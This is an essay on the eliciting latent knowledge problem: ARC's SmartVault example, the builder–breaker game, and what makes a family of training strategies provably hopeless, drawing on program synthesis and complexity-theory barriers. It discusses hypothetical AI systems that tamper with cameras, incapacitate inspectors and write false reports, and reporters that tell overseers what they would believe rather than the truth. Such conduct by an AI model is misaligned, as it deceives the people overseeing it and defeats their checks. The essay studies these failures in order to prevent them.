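# Counterexamples in Eliciting Latent Knowledge: When Repeated Failures Amount to a Barrier

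## The problem of eliciting latent knowledge and the builder–breaker game

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a machine-learning model to answer questions truthfully from what it knows, including questions whose answers humans cannot check. The knowledge is "latent" because the model uses it internally for some other job, such as forecasting what a camera will show, and that job does not require the model to put it into words. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021, works on the theory of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. In December of that year, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) set out the problem, a series of strategies for solving it, and a counterexample to each. The problem is still current. In August 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models,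 gave it as an example of an alignment task that humans find hard to supervise.

ARC studied the problem through a game. A builder proposes a way to train the model, and a breaker describes a possible situation in which that training produces a model that gives false answers even though it has the information to answer correctly. A few of the breaker's counterexamples recurred against quite different proposals. These repeated failures might show that whole families of proposals cannot work, or they might only reflect which proposals people happened to try. Telling which is true requires understanding how the game works, starting with the example ARC used.

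### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues imagine a building, the SmartVault, full of sensors and actuators that protect a diamond from thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the actuators, so an AI system operates them. The system's main component is a predictor, which forecasts future camera footage from the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions. People rate these forecasts, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search procedure picks the actions whose predicted footage that this model rates highest.

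Many of the action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so people can judge them only by the footage. Footage of a diamond on its pedestal looks equally good whether or not the diamond is there. The search may therefore choose a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or feeds the camera a false picture. This can happen without malice in the system, because the search ranks plans by their footage.

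More cameras would help for a while, but ARC does not want to rely on them because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat them all. ARC also thinks a world where people keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from their own security system is needlessly dangerous. A human inspector does not solve the problem either, because the inspector is just another sensor. In the worst case, the system incapacitates the inspector and writes the inspection report itself.

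The alternative is to ask the predictor. If it correctly forecasts what a doctored camera will show, its computation must somehow represent the doctoring, because the footage depends on it. An honest answer to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" would let people discard the bad plans without needing to understand how the theft works. To get such answers, ARC adds a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer people's questions.

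The baseline strategy, which most engineers would try first, is to train the reporter on cases that people understand. A weak AI operates the vault, so people can follow everything it does, including its clumsy attempts at tampering. They answer questions about these easy cases confidently, and the reporter learns to match their answers. The hope is that it will also answer honestly in the hard cases. Christiano and colleagues reject this strategy, though they find it plausible at first sight because the predictor already has a model of what is happening, and translating that model into human language may be the most natural way to answer.

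### Two reporters that fit the same data

ARC's test case uses Bayes nets to model how the predictor and the humans who label the data think. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables, called nodes, together with the probabilities of each node's values given the nodes it depends on. An arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. Inference means fixing the values of the observed nodes and computing how probable the values of all the others are. The predictor does inference in one Bayes net, and the humans do inference in another with different nodes.

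We write *s* for the state of the predictor's nodes, *h* for the state of the human's nodes, and *o* for everything a human can see: the early footage, the actions and the later footage.

The desired reporter is the direct translator, which applies a function *T* to the predictor's nodes to get the values of the human's nodes, *h* = *T*(*s*). Suppose the predictor has a node for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point, while the human has one node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". To translate, the reporter finds the points that the diamond occupies and checks which of the human's options they fall under. Christiano and colleagues admit that they have no general account of what *T* should be, or even why it should exist, but they only need test cases in which the right translation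 is obvious.

The unwanted reporter is the human simulator. It takes only *o* from the predictor and runs the human's own inference on it, so it reports what a human would believe given that evidence, P(*h* | *o*) in the human's net. Its answer uses none of the predictor's information about events outside the camera's view.

The table applies both reporters to the question "Is the diamond in the room?"

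| Situation | What the camera shows | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Diamond on pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries the diamond out in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief tapes a photograph over the lens and takes the diamond | A photograph with visible edges | No | No | No |
| A plan beyond human understanding removes the diamond and alters the camera signal without a trace | Diamond on pedestal | None in training; a human would say yes | No | Yes |

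The visible theft, the clumsy tampering and the quiet night are all training data. Both reporters match the label in all three cases, so their training losses are equal. More data like this would not distinguish them, because whenever humans label correctly, their belief matches the truth. The reporters give different answers only on the undetectable tampering, which the baseline strategy cannot label reliably because the labelers know only what they can learn from the footage and the actions.

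Labeling mistakes would make things worse. If the labelers missed a hidden theft and wrongly answered "yes", training would penalize the direct translator for correctly answering "no", but not the human simulator, which would reproduce the labelers' error. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside because they see plausible ways to reduce the error rate and think the problem is hard enough without errors.

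They claim only that nothing in the baseline strategy determines which of the two reporters training produces, not that gradient descent would produce the human simulator. Gradient descent is the standard procedure that adjusts a network step by step to reduce its errors. If training did produce the human simulator, the owner of the vault would be no better off, because any plan good enough to deceive a person would also get a reassuring answer from the reporter. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes a chatbot version of the problem, in which a language model that computes what its questioner is most likely to believe will answer "yes" when asked whether it is now completely honest.

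### Rules of the game

The exchange over the baseline strategy was one round of the game. The method is slightly older than the ELK report. Earlier in the same year Christiano (2021), in *My research methodology*, described his work as alternating between a plausible alignment algorithm and a plausible story about how it fails. With Cotra and Xu he gave the two halves of this routine to two players and divided a round into five steps:

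1. The builder proposes a training strategy, here the training on easy questions.
2. The breaker proposes a test case in which the strategy might fail, here the two different Bayes nets.
3. The builder describes the reporter that the strategy ought to yield in that test case, here the direct translator.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the strategy could yield instead, here the human simulator.
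5. The builder may attack the breaker's scenario by asking for more detail, by pointing out an inconsistency, or by arguing that the strategy would yield the good reporter after all.

If the builder wins, the breaker has to look for a new test case. Otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy, but often gets a chance to improve the desired reporter first, using ideas from the bad one.

The fifth step can seriously damage a counterexample. Christiano had told one failure story in which an AI predicts everything, including human behavior, by simulating atoms. He then noticed that the story was incoherent, because no computer can run a detailed atomic simulation of a scene that contains that same computer. He could repair it by supposing that the AI reasons in terms that are lower-level than human ones, or merely alien to humans, which raises the same difficulty without the paradox. The repaired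 story is less simple, and it is easy to imagine another story that could not be repaired.

Breakers also can't invoke just any reporter that fits the training data. A reporter that answers correctly in every year except 2022, when it says "banana", fits any data from earlier years. ARC does not accept such examples because it expects ordinary regularization (a training penalty or similar device that favors some models over others that fit equally well) to rule them out. The human simulator is a more serious candidate because the labels come from human judgment, so a reporter that copies that judgment is in one sense the correct model of the data.

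Neither player has to specify every detail. The builder usually opens a round with a broad idea that many concrete strategies could implement, and the breaker first tries to defeat the entire category. The builder fills in details to make the breaker's job easier only if this proves difficult. A win before that point is a claim about a strategy family, a set of strategies that share some stated feature. Christiano and colleagues compare the missing details to the steps a mathematician leaves out of an informal proof. Somebody must be able to supply them on demand, and a counterexample that nobody can make precise suggests that the breaker has overstepped. Much of what the counterexamples can prove about whole families depends on someone being able to supply these details, though the players rarely have to supply all of them.

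To win, the breaker must show that the model answered badly although it knew better. This comes down to three things.

The model has to understand the question. It understands well enough if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about the words involved, because confusion over "diamond" or "still in the room" then could not explain a false answer.

Its answer also has to be unambiguously wrong, so the breaker can use only plain facts and central cases. A thief quickly swapping the diamond for a fake and running off with the original is a central case of undetected robbery, but someone replacing the diamond's atoms with other carbon atoms, one at a time over many years, is not. The breaker also couldn't win with a case where the AI attributes the flu to viruses and its human questioners attribute it to miasma, because the human concept isn't detailed enough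 to determine what the right answer would be.

The model must also know that the answer is wrong. The best sign of this is that the model correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while its reporter denies that the event happened. An appendix to the ELK report adds a more technical sign, which is that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact, and this tracking partly explains why the model predicts well. The theft in the last row of the table meets all three conditions.

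The game has no formal definition of "knowing", and human judgment decides disputed rounds. In the comments on *ARC's first technical report* (2021), the post that announced the work, ARC's researchers granted that they had no precise definition of "unambiguous" either. They were comfortable with that for the time being because the existing proposals failed in plain cases, but they allowed that sharper definitions might help solve the problem, or that their counterexamples might have flaws they had not noticed. This seems a fair defense of individual refutations. A claim about a whole family of strategies requires a plain failure for each member, and Christiano and colleagues foresaw that some future strategy might leave only debatable failures.

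### The worst-case standard and competitiveness

ARC drops a strategy as soon as the breaker finds one plausible case in which it fails, however unlikely. Christiano treats a failure story as plausible until someone shows that it contradicts itself or something known about the world. Many people who hear of the method suspect that no algorithm could pass this test.

The same rule also covers the objection that real neural networks don't do inference in Bayes nets. Nothing in logic or physics prevents a predictor from working that way, so a strategy has to work even if one does. ARC also argues that a messy predictor probably does something like this inference among much else, and Christiano knows of no alignment proposal that works because a model is messy. Similar counterexamples applied when ARC tried other simple test cases, including one in which reasoning takes the form of logical deduction.

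ARC uses this standard mainly because a method that works on AI systems of roughly human ability may break down soon after they surpass it, when researchers may have no time to develop another. Clear warnings may not arrive until the danger is close. ARC therefore wants strategies that work however far developers scale up their models and whatever those models learn. It also expects the worst case to be easier to work on in some respects. Thinking of one way an algorithm could fail takes less effort than finding out how it behaves in practice, and researchers can examine many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement one. ARC acknowledges in *ARC's Theoretical Alignment Research* that the approach may completely miss strategies that exploit structure in realistic machine-learning models.

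Shlegeris (2021) argues in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* that people often confuse different reasons for assuming the worst. Even a single weak spot is a serious problem if an adversary is looking for one. If a process picks from a space of possibilities without any hostile aim, as Shlegeris thinks gradient descent does, the danger depends on how common the bad ones are. Cryptographers have another reason. They assume that an eavesdropper reads every message because a scheme that is secure under that assumption is also secure under milder ones.

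ARC's standard most closely resembles the cryptographers', but the SmartVault also contains the other two situations. The search over plans behaves like an adversary because it selects for whatever people and reporters will approve. Training the reporter isn't adversarial in this way. It could produce a human simulator, but the counterexample doesn't establish how likely that is. A strategy that fails ARC's test may therefore still work most of the time, and only experiments on trained models can show how often.

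ARC also requires competitiveness, which it measures against the "unaligned benchmark", the system that developers would train if they ignored honesty. A solution to ELK must train with a similar amount of computation, run in similar time, and do the original task about as well when nobody is asking questions. Ideally, the extra computation for training would grow more slowly than the benchmark's own. How small the overhead has to be is partly an empirical question. Christiano remarks that it matters greatly whether an aligned system needs 1.01 times or 101 times the resources of an unaligned one.

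The reason for the limit is economic. If searching for plans that no human understands turns out to be very effective, there will be strong incentives to build systems that do it, and someone may deploy them despite the risk. A safe alternative that costs many times as much would do little to prevent that. Shlegeris counts this among the deliberately pessimistic assumptions, so researchers can adopt it without believing that governments and companies will fail to coordinate at all.

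The competitiveness requirement has a large effect on who wins. Without it, a builder could meet many objections by giving people and their AI assistants as many years as they need to work out what the predictor knows. The requirement lets a breaker defeat a strategy by showing that it is honest but uses too many resources. A barrier that rests on such an argument applies only to methods that use few resources.

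### Two ways of succeeding

Christiano's method has two "victory conditions". One is an algorithm, precise enough to implement, for which nobody can tell a plausible failure story. He does not expect a proof of safety, and hopes at best for convincing arguments and some years of unsuccessful attempts to find a failure. Much practical work would follow.

The other applies when failure stories accumulate and no new algorithms appear. Christiano would then try to generalize the stories into a single account of why alignment could be impossible. He counts this as a success because such an account would show where the fundamental difficulty lies and which additional facts about the world any working method would have to rely on. The search for barriers belongs to this step. An informal barrier is an unproved argument that one counterexample, or one recipe for making counterexamples, defeats every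 strategy in a family.

This approach is modeled on theoretical computer science, where, in Christiano's experience, people surprisingly often either solve a problem or come to understand why they cannot. Theorists also start with a vague hard case, such as a network of two dense clusters joined by only two links, and tell a story about how an algorithm fails on it. But they can then write down every node and link, while nobody can completely specify a story about the world. Christiano concedes that this gives theorists a better-grounded sense of what counts as a hard case. A reader of his essay brought up the computer scientist Nancy Lynch, who advised people working on impossibility proofs in distributed computing to alternate between trying to prove a task impossible and trying to find a way to do it, because it may be possible after all.

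In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski describes the game as mapping the space of possibilities and marking the regions that will not work. Marking a region takes more than a list of failed attempts inside it, and the ELK report's version of the second victory condition reflects this. Christiano and colleagues hope for either a solution that appears to work on paper or a test case that defeats every algorithm they can think of *and* undermines their intuition that ELK ought to be possible. They have that intuition because one can say what an honest reporter would do in the Bayes-net test case, so it seems that some way of training should produce one. A test case that only defeats the known strategies does not undermine this reasoning.

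By that measure, nobody had found a barrier in December 2021. Christiano and colleagues thought that several of their ideas could handle the simplest version of the human simulator, and they were no longer sure that the technical difficulties reflected a fundamental one. They wrote that if there was a fundamental difficulty, nobody had yet produced a counterexample that captured it cleanly. Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists.

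## What separates a barrier from a run of failures

Whether a family of strategies in the builder–breaker game is hopeless depends on how its defeats are related, so counting lost rounds can't answer the question. The relationship is easier to see if we write the builder's aim as a logical statement.

### The loop behind the game

The builder tries to show that a single strategy *s* is safe in every plausible world *w*. In symbols, this is ∃*s* ∀*w* Safe(*s*, *w*). A world includes both the kind of predictor that training happens to produce and events outside the computer, so a test case describes a world but leaves most of its details unspecified.

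Computer scientists have a standard way of attacking statements of this form, as the alignment researcher Rohin Shah explained in the comments on *My research methodology*:

1. Pick any strategy *s*, and start an empty list of worlds.
2. Look for a world in which *s* is not safe. If there is none, *s* is a solution.
3. Otherwise, add that world to the list, and look for a strategy that is safe in every world on the list.
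4. Return to step 2 with the new strategy.

The original statement is hard because it involves all strategies and all worlds at once. Step 2 involves only one strategy, and step 3 only a short list of worlds, so each is a simpler search.

In Shah's description, the loop ends when step 2 finds no bad world. It can also end at step 3, if no strategy is safe in every world on the list. The list then proves that the builder's statement is false. A computer can sometimes establish that no strategy is safe in all the listed worlds, but when human builders run out of ideas, we learn only that nobody has thought of one that is.

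Step 2 has the same weakness when people carry it out. One commenter objected that a strategy has to survive every plausible story, which seems to require understanding how the algorithm behaves. Christiano replied that researchers could iterate quickly until they had an algorithm for which failure stories were hard to find. He said they were a long way from having one. Once they had one, they would look for an argument that no failure story can exist.

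The opposite of the builder's statement is that every strategy fails in some world. Researchers can rarely show anything about all strategies, so they usually restrict the claim to a family *F*. There are three grades of negative result:

| Grade | What someone has shown | In symbols | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted list | Each strategy tried so far fails in some world | ¬Safe(*s*₁, *w*₁), …, ¬Safe(*s*ₙ, *w*ₙ) | Everything not on the list, including small repairs |
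| Recipe | A rule turns any strategy in *F* into a world where that strategy fails | ∀*s*∈*F* ∃*w* ¬Safe(*s*, *w*) | Strategies outside *F* |
| Fixed case | One world defeats every strategy in *F* | ∃*w* ∀*s*∈*F* ¬Safe(*s*, *w*) | Strategies outside *F* |

A recipe lets the breaker choose the world after seeing the strategy. A fixed case is a recipe that gives the same world for every strategy, so the breaker can choose that world in advance, but many recipes give different worlds for different strategies.

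A fixed counterexample that defeats every strategy in a family, or a recipe that produces one for each strategy, is enough to reject the family under ARC's worst-case standard. A fixed case needs only one plausibility check, but a recipe may produce increasingly strange worlds as the strategies get more sophisticated, and each world has to be plausible. The human simulator's test case has so far refuted only the baseline strategy, so it doesn't yet count as a barrier.

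### Four points that defeat an infinite family

Program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from a description of what they should do, is an example where every part is precise. Researchers in the field widely use the loop that Shah described, which they call counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. Hu, Breck and colleagues (2019) use it in *Proving Unrealizability for Syntax-Guided Synthesis* to prove that some synthesis problems have no solution.

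Their main example asks for an expression that computes max(*x*, *y*), the larger of two whole numbers. A grammar determines which expressions are allowed. In the restricted version, an expression may contain only *x*, *y*, 0, 1 and addition. There are infinitely many such expressions, so nobody can test them all, but each one simplifies to *ax* + *by* + *c* for some whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c*.

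Four inputs are enough to rule them all out:

- At (0, 0) the larger number is 0, so *c* = 0.
- At (1, 0) it is 1, so *a* + *c* = 1 and therefore *a* = 1.
- At (0, 1) it is 1, so *b* + *c* = 1 and therefore *b* = 1.
- At (1, 1) it is 1, but *a* + *b* + *c* = 2.

No expression in the family gets all four right. All four points are necessary, because any three of them can be matched by some allowed expression. Without (1, 1), *x* + *y* works. Without (0, 0), the constant 1 works. Without (1, 0), *y* works, and without (0, 1), *x* works. A user who enters all four inputs would be a fixed case on which every expression in the family fails.

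The loop can find these points by itself. Hu and colleagues start it with the single input (0, 1), for which the search might propose *x* + 1. A checker then finds that *x* + 1 gives the wrong answer at (0, 0), and the loop adds that point to the list. After two more rounds, the list contains all four points. To show that no expression fits them, the tool translates the grammar into a program that makes arbitrary choices. Each run builds one allowed expression and evaluates it on all four points. An ordinary program analyzer then proves, in about half a second, that every run gets at least one point wrong.

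The result no longer holds if the grammar also allows "if" and comparisons, because "if *x* > *y* then *x*, else *y*" is correct everywhere. The proof then fails at the claim that every expression simplifies to *ax* + *by* + *c*. So the four points show that addition alone is too weak, but they leave open whether a program can compute the maximum. Hu and colleagues use such results to show that a program uses as few "if"s as possible. If a solver finds a program with one "if", a proof that no program works without "if" shows that one is the minimum.

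### When every member fails but no fixed test shows it

A family can contain no solution to a task even though, for every finite list of inputs, some member gets them all right. Hu and colleagues prove this with the task of returning the input *x* unchanged. Their grammar allows 0, 1, addition, "if", and tests of whether *x* equals some value, but an expression cannot return *x* itself.

Each allowed expression has only finitely many possible outputs, because it has to spell out each one. The breaker can therefore refute any given expression by choosing an input that is not among its outputs. But if the breaker announces the test inputs in advance, say 3, 8 and 20, the builder can pass with "if *x* = 3 then 3, else if *x* = 8 then 8, else 20". The same method works for any finite list, so no fixed test defeats this family, and the loop never stops.

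To someone watching the loop, the builder would seem to be making progress. Each version handles every counterexample found so far, and the next failure always looks like one more gap to fill. A family that does contain a solution can produce the same record for a long time before anyone finds it. The difference is that a one-sentence argument rules out a solution here, because a finite number of outputs can't match an infinite number of inputs. That argument does not depend on how many rounds people have played.

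Such arguments can be hard to find even for precisely defined families. No algorithm can decide in general whether a synthesis problem has a solution. The tool of Hu and colleagues proved that 59 of 132 problems with restricted grammars were unsolvable, while existing solvers proved none. On a version that asked for the largest of four numbers, it ran out of time after collecting 17 inputs. *Exact and Approximate Methods for Proving Unrealizability of Syntax-Guided Synthesis Problems* (Hu, Cyphert and colleagues, 2020) describes a later tool, from largely the same team, that proved 70 of the same 132 unsolvable. *Unrealizability Logic* (2022) provides a proof system for writing such arguments explicitly. Since formal proofs often can't be found even for synthesis problems, the lack of a proof that a family of training strategies contains no solution is only weak evidence that it contains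 one.

### Three barriers around P versus NP

The best-known barriers are in complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory and other resources computations need. The field's central open question is whether P equals NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps bounded by some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time. Most researchers believe that the classes differ, but nobody has proved it. A barrier here applies to a family of proofs and shows that none of them can settle the question.

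#### Relativization and what IP = PSPACE showed

Baker, Gill and Solovay found the first of these barriers in 1975. It uses oracles, imaginary devices that answer any question about some fixed set in a single step. A proof relativizes if it remains valid when every machine in it can consult the same oracle. Many proofs relativize because they only require one machine to simulate another step by step, and the simulating machine can consult the oracle whenever the simulated one does.

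*P ?= NP* (Aaronson, 2017) explains the idea behind the result. The first oracle, *A*, solves a hardest problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. With this oracle, P machines and NP machines can solve the same problems, so P equals NP relative to *A*. The second oracle, *B*, gives access to a long string of random bits, and the problem is to decide whether the first 2ⁿ bits contain a run of *n* ones. A proof of "yes" only has to give the run's location, but a machine without that hint has to search through exponentially many bits, so P and NP differ relative to *B*.

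A relativizing proof that P differs from NP would therefore also prove that they differ relative to *A*, which is false. A relativizing proof that they are equal would also prove that they are equal relative to *B*, which is false too. This is a fixed case because the two oracles are chosen in advance and rule out every relativizing proof in either direction.

Baker, Gill and Solovay called the result further evidence of the question's difficulty and thought that ordinary diagonalization was unlikely to suffice. Diagonalization constructs a problem on which every machine in some list gives at least one wrong answer. Others drew a stronger conclusion. According to Hartmanis, Chang and colleagues in *Relativization*, finding oracles that gave opposite answers to an open problem became a standard way to argue that the problem was out of reach. They quote John Hopcroft, who wrote in 1984 that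 nobody had yet solved any such problem and that people generally took this as evidence that the solutions lay beyond current mathematics.

Researchers later solved a problem of this kind, which concerned the class IP. IP is the class of problems for which a powerful but untrustworthy prover can use a conversation to convince a polynomial-time verifier with random bits that the answer is "yes". Fortnow and Sipser had constructed an oracle relative to which IP does not even contain coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have quickly checkable proofs. Within a few years, Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan got around this obstacle by proving that IP does contain coNP without the oracle, and Shamir extended their result to IP = PSPACE.

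Their technique, arithmetization, turns logic into algebra. It replaces "*x* and *y*" with the product *xy*, and "not *x*" with 1 − *x*, so a formula becomes a polynomial over a finite field (a finite number system with the usual rules of arithmetic). Two different one-variable polynomials of degree *d* agree on at most *d* points, so if the field is much larger than *d*, a verifier who checks the prover's claims at random points will almost certainly catch a false one. The translation requires a formula built from known logical operations. An oracle's answers come with no such formula, so the proof does not relativize.

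Baker, Gill and Solovay's theorem still holds, so no relativizing proof can settle P versus NP. IP = PSPACE refuted the further belief that a problem is out of reach if different oracles resolve it in opposite ways. Hartmanis and colleagues add that this belief had been untenable since 1977, when Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant proved that a given amount of memory allows more computation than the same amount of time. Their proof uses simulation and diagonalization, which people assumed always relativize, yet their result is false relative to some oracles. Hartmanis and colleagues think later results such as IP = PSPACE were the first too compelling to ignore.

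#### Natural proofs

Razborov and Rudich's barrier is about proofs that a problem needs large circuits. A circuit is a fixed network of logical gates. If some NP problem needed circuits whose size grows faster than any polynomial, P and NP would be different. Aaronson explains that many known proofs that a problem needs large circuits implicitly contain a test for hard functions. The test examines all 2ⁿ outputs of a function with *n* input bits and runs in time polynomial in the size of that table. A sizable share of random functions pass the test, but no function that the circuits in question can compute does. Razborov and Rudich call a proof natural if it yields such a test.

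Suppose these circuits can compute pseudorandom functions, which no test this fast can distinguish from random ones. Yet this test would distinguish them, because many random functions pass it and no pseudorandom function does. This is a recipe for turning any natural proof against such circuits into an algorithm that breaks the pseudorandom functions. The barrier depends on an unproved assumption, for example that factoring large numbers is hard enough for such functions to exist.

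The natural proofs barrier fits the history of circuit complexity well. Researchers have proved strong limits on what circuits can compute with a fixed number of layers of "and", "or" and "not" gates, and these circuits are too weak to compute pseudorandom functions. Progress stopped just above that level, at circuits with threshold gates, which probably can compute them. But Aaronson notes that strong limits are also missing for certain classes of circuits in between, although nobody has a candidate pseudorandom function there. Natural proofs might still succeed for these classes, so the barrier doesn't explain every failure.

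#### Algebrization

Diagonalization is not natural in this sense, and arithmetization does not relativize, so researchers combined the two and proved some limits on circuits that avoid both barriers. Aaronson and Wigderson (2008), in *Algebrization*, asked whether there was a third barrier. In their version of the oracle test, when a proof has one machine simulate another, the simulating machine gets both the oracle and a low-degree extension of it, a low-degree polynomial that agrees with the oracle on inputs of zeros and ones. This extension provides the algebra that arithmetization needs. They showed that IP = PSPACE passes this test, and that no proof that passes it can settle P versus NP.

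The new family thus includes the technique that fell outside the old one. The new family's boundary is not entirely clear, because it might be possible to combine several steps that each algebrize into a proof that does not.

Complexity theory also has problems where people have failed for a long time and no barrier explains why. In *Arithmetic natural proofs theory is sought*, Aaronson contrasts P versus NP with the problem of showing that the permanent needs large arithmetic circuits. (The permanent is defined like the determinant of a matrix, but without the minus signs.) He wanted a theory that would explain the lack of progress on the permanent, as natural proofs does for ordinary circuits. Many people suspected an analogous barrier, but without such a theory they could not tell which techniques to avoid.

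### A checklist for informal barriers

These examples suggest five requirements for an argument that a family of training strategies cannot work:

1. The family has a definition that lets people decide whether a new strategy belongs to it before they know whether the strategy fails.
2. There is a fixed hard case, or a recipe that produces one for each strategy.
3. An argument covers every member of the family, including those that nobody has proposed.
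4. There is evidence that the strategies people have actually tried belong to the family.
5. The argument doesn't prove too much. If it would also rule out something that works, it contains a mistake.

The proof about max(*x*, *y*) meets all of these. The grammar defines the family, the four points are the hard case, and a few lines of algebra cover every member. An argument about training strategies will rarely be this tidy, because nobody has a grammar that generates them. Family boundaries are also hard to draw. When Shah asked why Christiano had moved on from an earlier proposal, iterated amplification, Christiano answered in the comments on *My research methodology* that no clean line separates a big change to an algorithm from a new algorithm. If a builder answers a counterexample with a big change, the new version may no longer belong to the family, in which case the argument doesn't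 apply to it. It helps to define a family by something one can inspect, such as which data the reporter's training signal depends on.

Relativization shows why the fourth requirement is separate from the third. The argument was correct for the whole family of relativizing proofs. People overestimated what it ruled out because they assumed that all standard techniques relativized, and nobody had checked this carefully.

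The clearest example of the fifth requirement comes from monotone circuits, which use "and" and "or" gates but no "not" gates. In 1985, Razborov proved that such circuits need a superpolynomial number of gates to decide whether a network contains a large group of nodes that are all connected to each other. That problem is one of the hardest in NP, and for some months the result looked like a possible route to proving that P differs from NP. Then Razborov showed that monotone circuits also need to be very large to solve a matching problem, which involves pairing up nodes, even though ordinary computers can solve it in polynomial time. Aaronson's survey concludes that the first result shows only the weakness of monotone circuits. It no longer applies once "not" gates are allowed, much as the limit in the four-point example no longer applies once "if" is allowed.

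ELK has no accepted solution on which to test an argument in this way, but the argument can be tested on easier problems instead. Training on human labels often works well when people can check every answer. If an argument against label-based training never relies on some answers being uncheckable, it implies that training fails in these cases too, so it must be wrong somewhere.

### The failure story that always works

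In the comments on *My research methodology*, Shah worried that the breaker's method might prove too much, because a generic story seemed to defeat any proposal. In this story, developers fail to consider a certain circumstance when they design a training algorithm. The model learns a rule of thumb that works in every circumstance they did consider but fails in this one, which then occurs. Shah admitted that he usually could not name the circumstance or the rule, and he did not claim that the story was likely. But it was consistent with everything he knew about the world, which seemed to be all that Christiano required of a plausible story.

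The generic story looks like a recipe for counterexamples because it applies to every strategy. But it applies equally to every bridge, since the engineers may have overlooked some load. Christiano also used the bridge comparison elsewhere in the discussion, saying he would wonder why anyone expected to be able to build a bridge that stays up even in the worst case. An AI that searches for ingenious ways to kill its maker felt different to him, more like a security hole in software, which a programmer could have avoided. His method tests whether developers can always prevent this particular kind of disaster, while the generic story shows only that something unforeseen can always go wrong.

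Christiano replied that a story has to explain how something bad happens and hold up when made concrete. He starts with the claim that the algorithm failed and asks what kind of model training produced, given that the model must behave well on the training data and still do something terrible elsewhere. He then attacks the story by looking for another model that does even better on the training data, or that training would find more easily. He backtracks if the details contradict one another, but if they keep fitting together, he accepts the story and looks for a new algorithm or a new assumption about the world.

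Shah answered that his story still seemed to pass, and asked how the stories that Christiano accepts differ from it. Christiano conceded that telling them apart takes discretion. He can ask for more detail on any point, but nobody can specify a billion parameters one at a time, so after a limited number of questions he has to judge whether the story is plausible enough. Shah said that they did not really disagree, but he did not think he could reproduce Christiano's judgments.

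This concession weakens any barrier that depends on one person's sense of plausibility, but the generic story is still inadequate. The recipe for the task of returning *x* produces a number that anyone can enter to see the program fail. In Shah's story, the breaker has to find a circumstance that nobody considered, but has no method for finding it. For ELK, the breaker has to describe what the predictor computes, what the bad reporter computes, and a question that this reporter answers falsely. Other people can then check the case, even if they disagree about how likely it is.

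The checklist can be applied to a more ambitious argument in the same comments, where a commenter named Ofer proposed a failure story for every competitive scheme that relies on helper models. Suppose that no model is both capable enough to help make other models safe and simple enough for people to verify without further help. Then developers following any such scheme will at some point train a dangerous helper that they cannot check. As evidence, Ofer pointed out that evolution produced simple early mammals and capable humans, but apparently no creature that met both conditions.

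The family is reasonably clear, and the reasoning covers all its members. The hard case is weaker because it rests on the assumption that no suitable helper exists, which is most of what a defender of helper models would dispute. The story also includes no account of what kind of task would make verification and usefulness incompatible. The analogy with evolution offers limited support, since evolution wasn't selecting for creatures that people could verify. Ofer anticipated this objection and answered that developers don't know how to select for verifiability either. That is a fair reply about current methods, but the argument then depends on what developers know how to do rather than on a property of every scheme in the family.

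Nancy Lynch advises alternating between seeking an algorithm and seeking an impossibility proof. This can improve such arguments, because getting stuck on one can help with the other. Someone who tries to extend the four-point proof to expressions with "if" will get stuck at the claim that every expression has the form *ax* + *by* + *c*, which shows which operation a solution needs. If attempts to compute the maximum by addition keep failing on the same four points, the person making them already has most of the proof. In the builder–breaker game, even a general argument that falls short is useful, because the builder should next try the strategies it doesn't cover.

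## Paper counterexamples to strategies that improve the training data

The baseline strategy fails on paper because observers can label only what they can work out from the footage and the actions. An obvious fix is to get the labels from someone who knows more. Christiano and colleagues tried a human operator, AI assistants and a method that rewrites human beliefs.

### An operator who planned the tampering

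A trusted person operates the SmartVault by hand and tries to fool other people who watch the footage, then answers the questions in their place. Because the operator knows the plan, the labels can be correct even when the plan would deceive an equally intelligent observer.

Suppose a person could think of 100 vulnerabilities in the camera's software. The operator comes up with numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around number 9. An observer might think of numbers 12, 17 and 90, find no sign of them, and conclude that nobody touched the camera. Encryption can give the operator a much larger advantage, because an operator can encrypt a text quickly while an equally able observer might need exponentially long to recover it.

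A reporter that copies the observer now answers "yes" where the operator's label is "no", so training penalizes it. The direct translator does better but still gets some labels wrong, because an operator will occasionally fool the predictor too.

The breaker responds with a more thorough reporter. The operator's plan uses only concepts from the human Bayes net, so an observer could follow it if somebody explained it, and a reporter could use the same concepts to check for all 100 vulnerabilities. Perfect inference in the human net would take too much computation, so Christiano and colleagues assume only that the reporter does the best inference it can. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the doctored footage will look normal, it must have identified the vulnerability, and they expect that this reporter can too. If the predictor misses the tampering, the direct translator also gives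 the wrong answer. The training data therefore doesn't favor the direct translator.

The two reporters disagree when the AI uses knowledge that no human has. For example, a plan might corrupt the camera's memory through a property of transistors, under conditions that look harmless to anyone who doesn't know the physics. The thorough reporter finds nothing in the human net that indicates tampering, so it reports that the diamond is safe.

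This reporter in effect predicts what a human operator would say, and a human could have found such a plan only by luck, without understanding it. Christiano and colleagues concede that a lucky operator is not the most likely explanation of the plan, but they think the reporter could plausibly generalize this way because training never included anything so improbable. The most likely explanation might also be worse, for example that someone has killed the operator and a more intelligent AI is choosing the actions.

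### Assistants that extend human understanding

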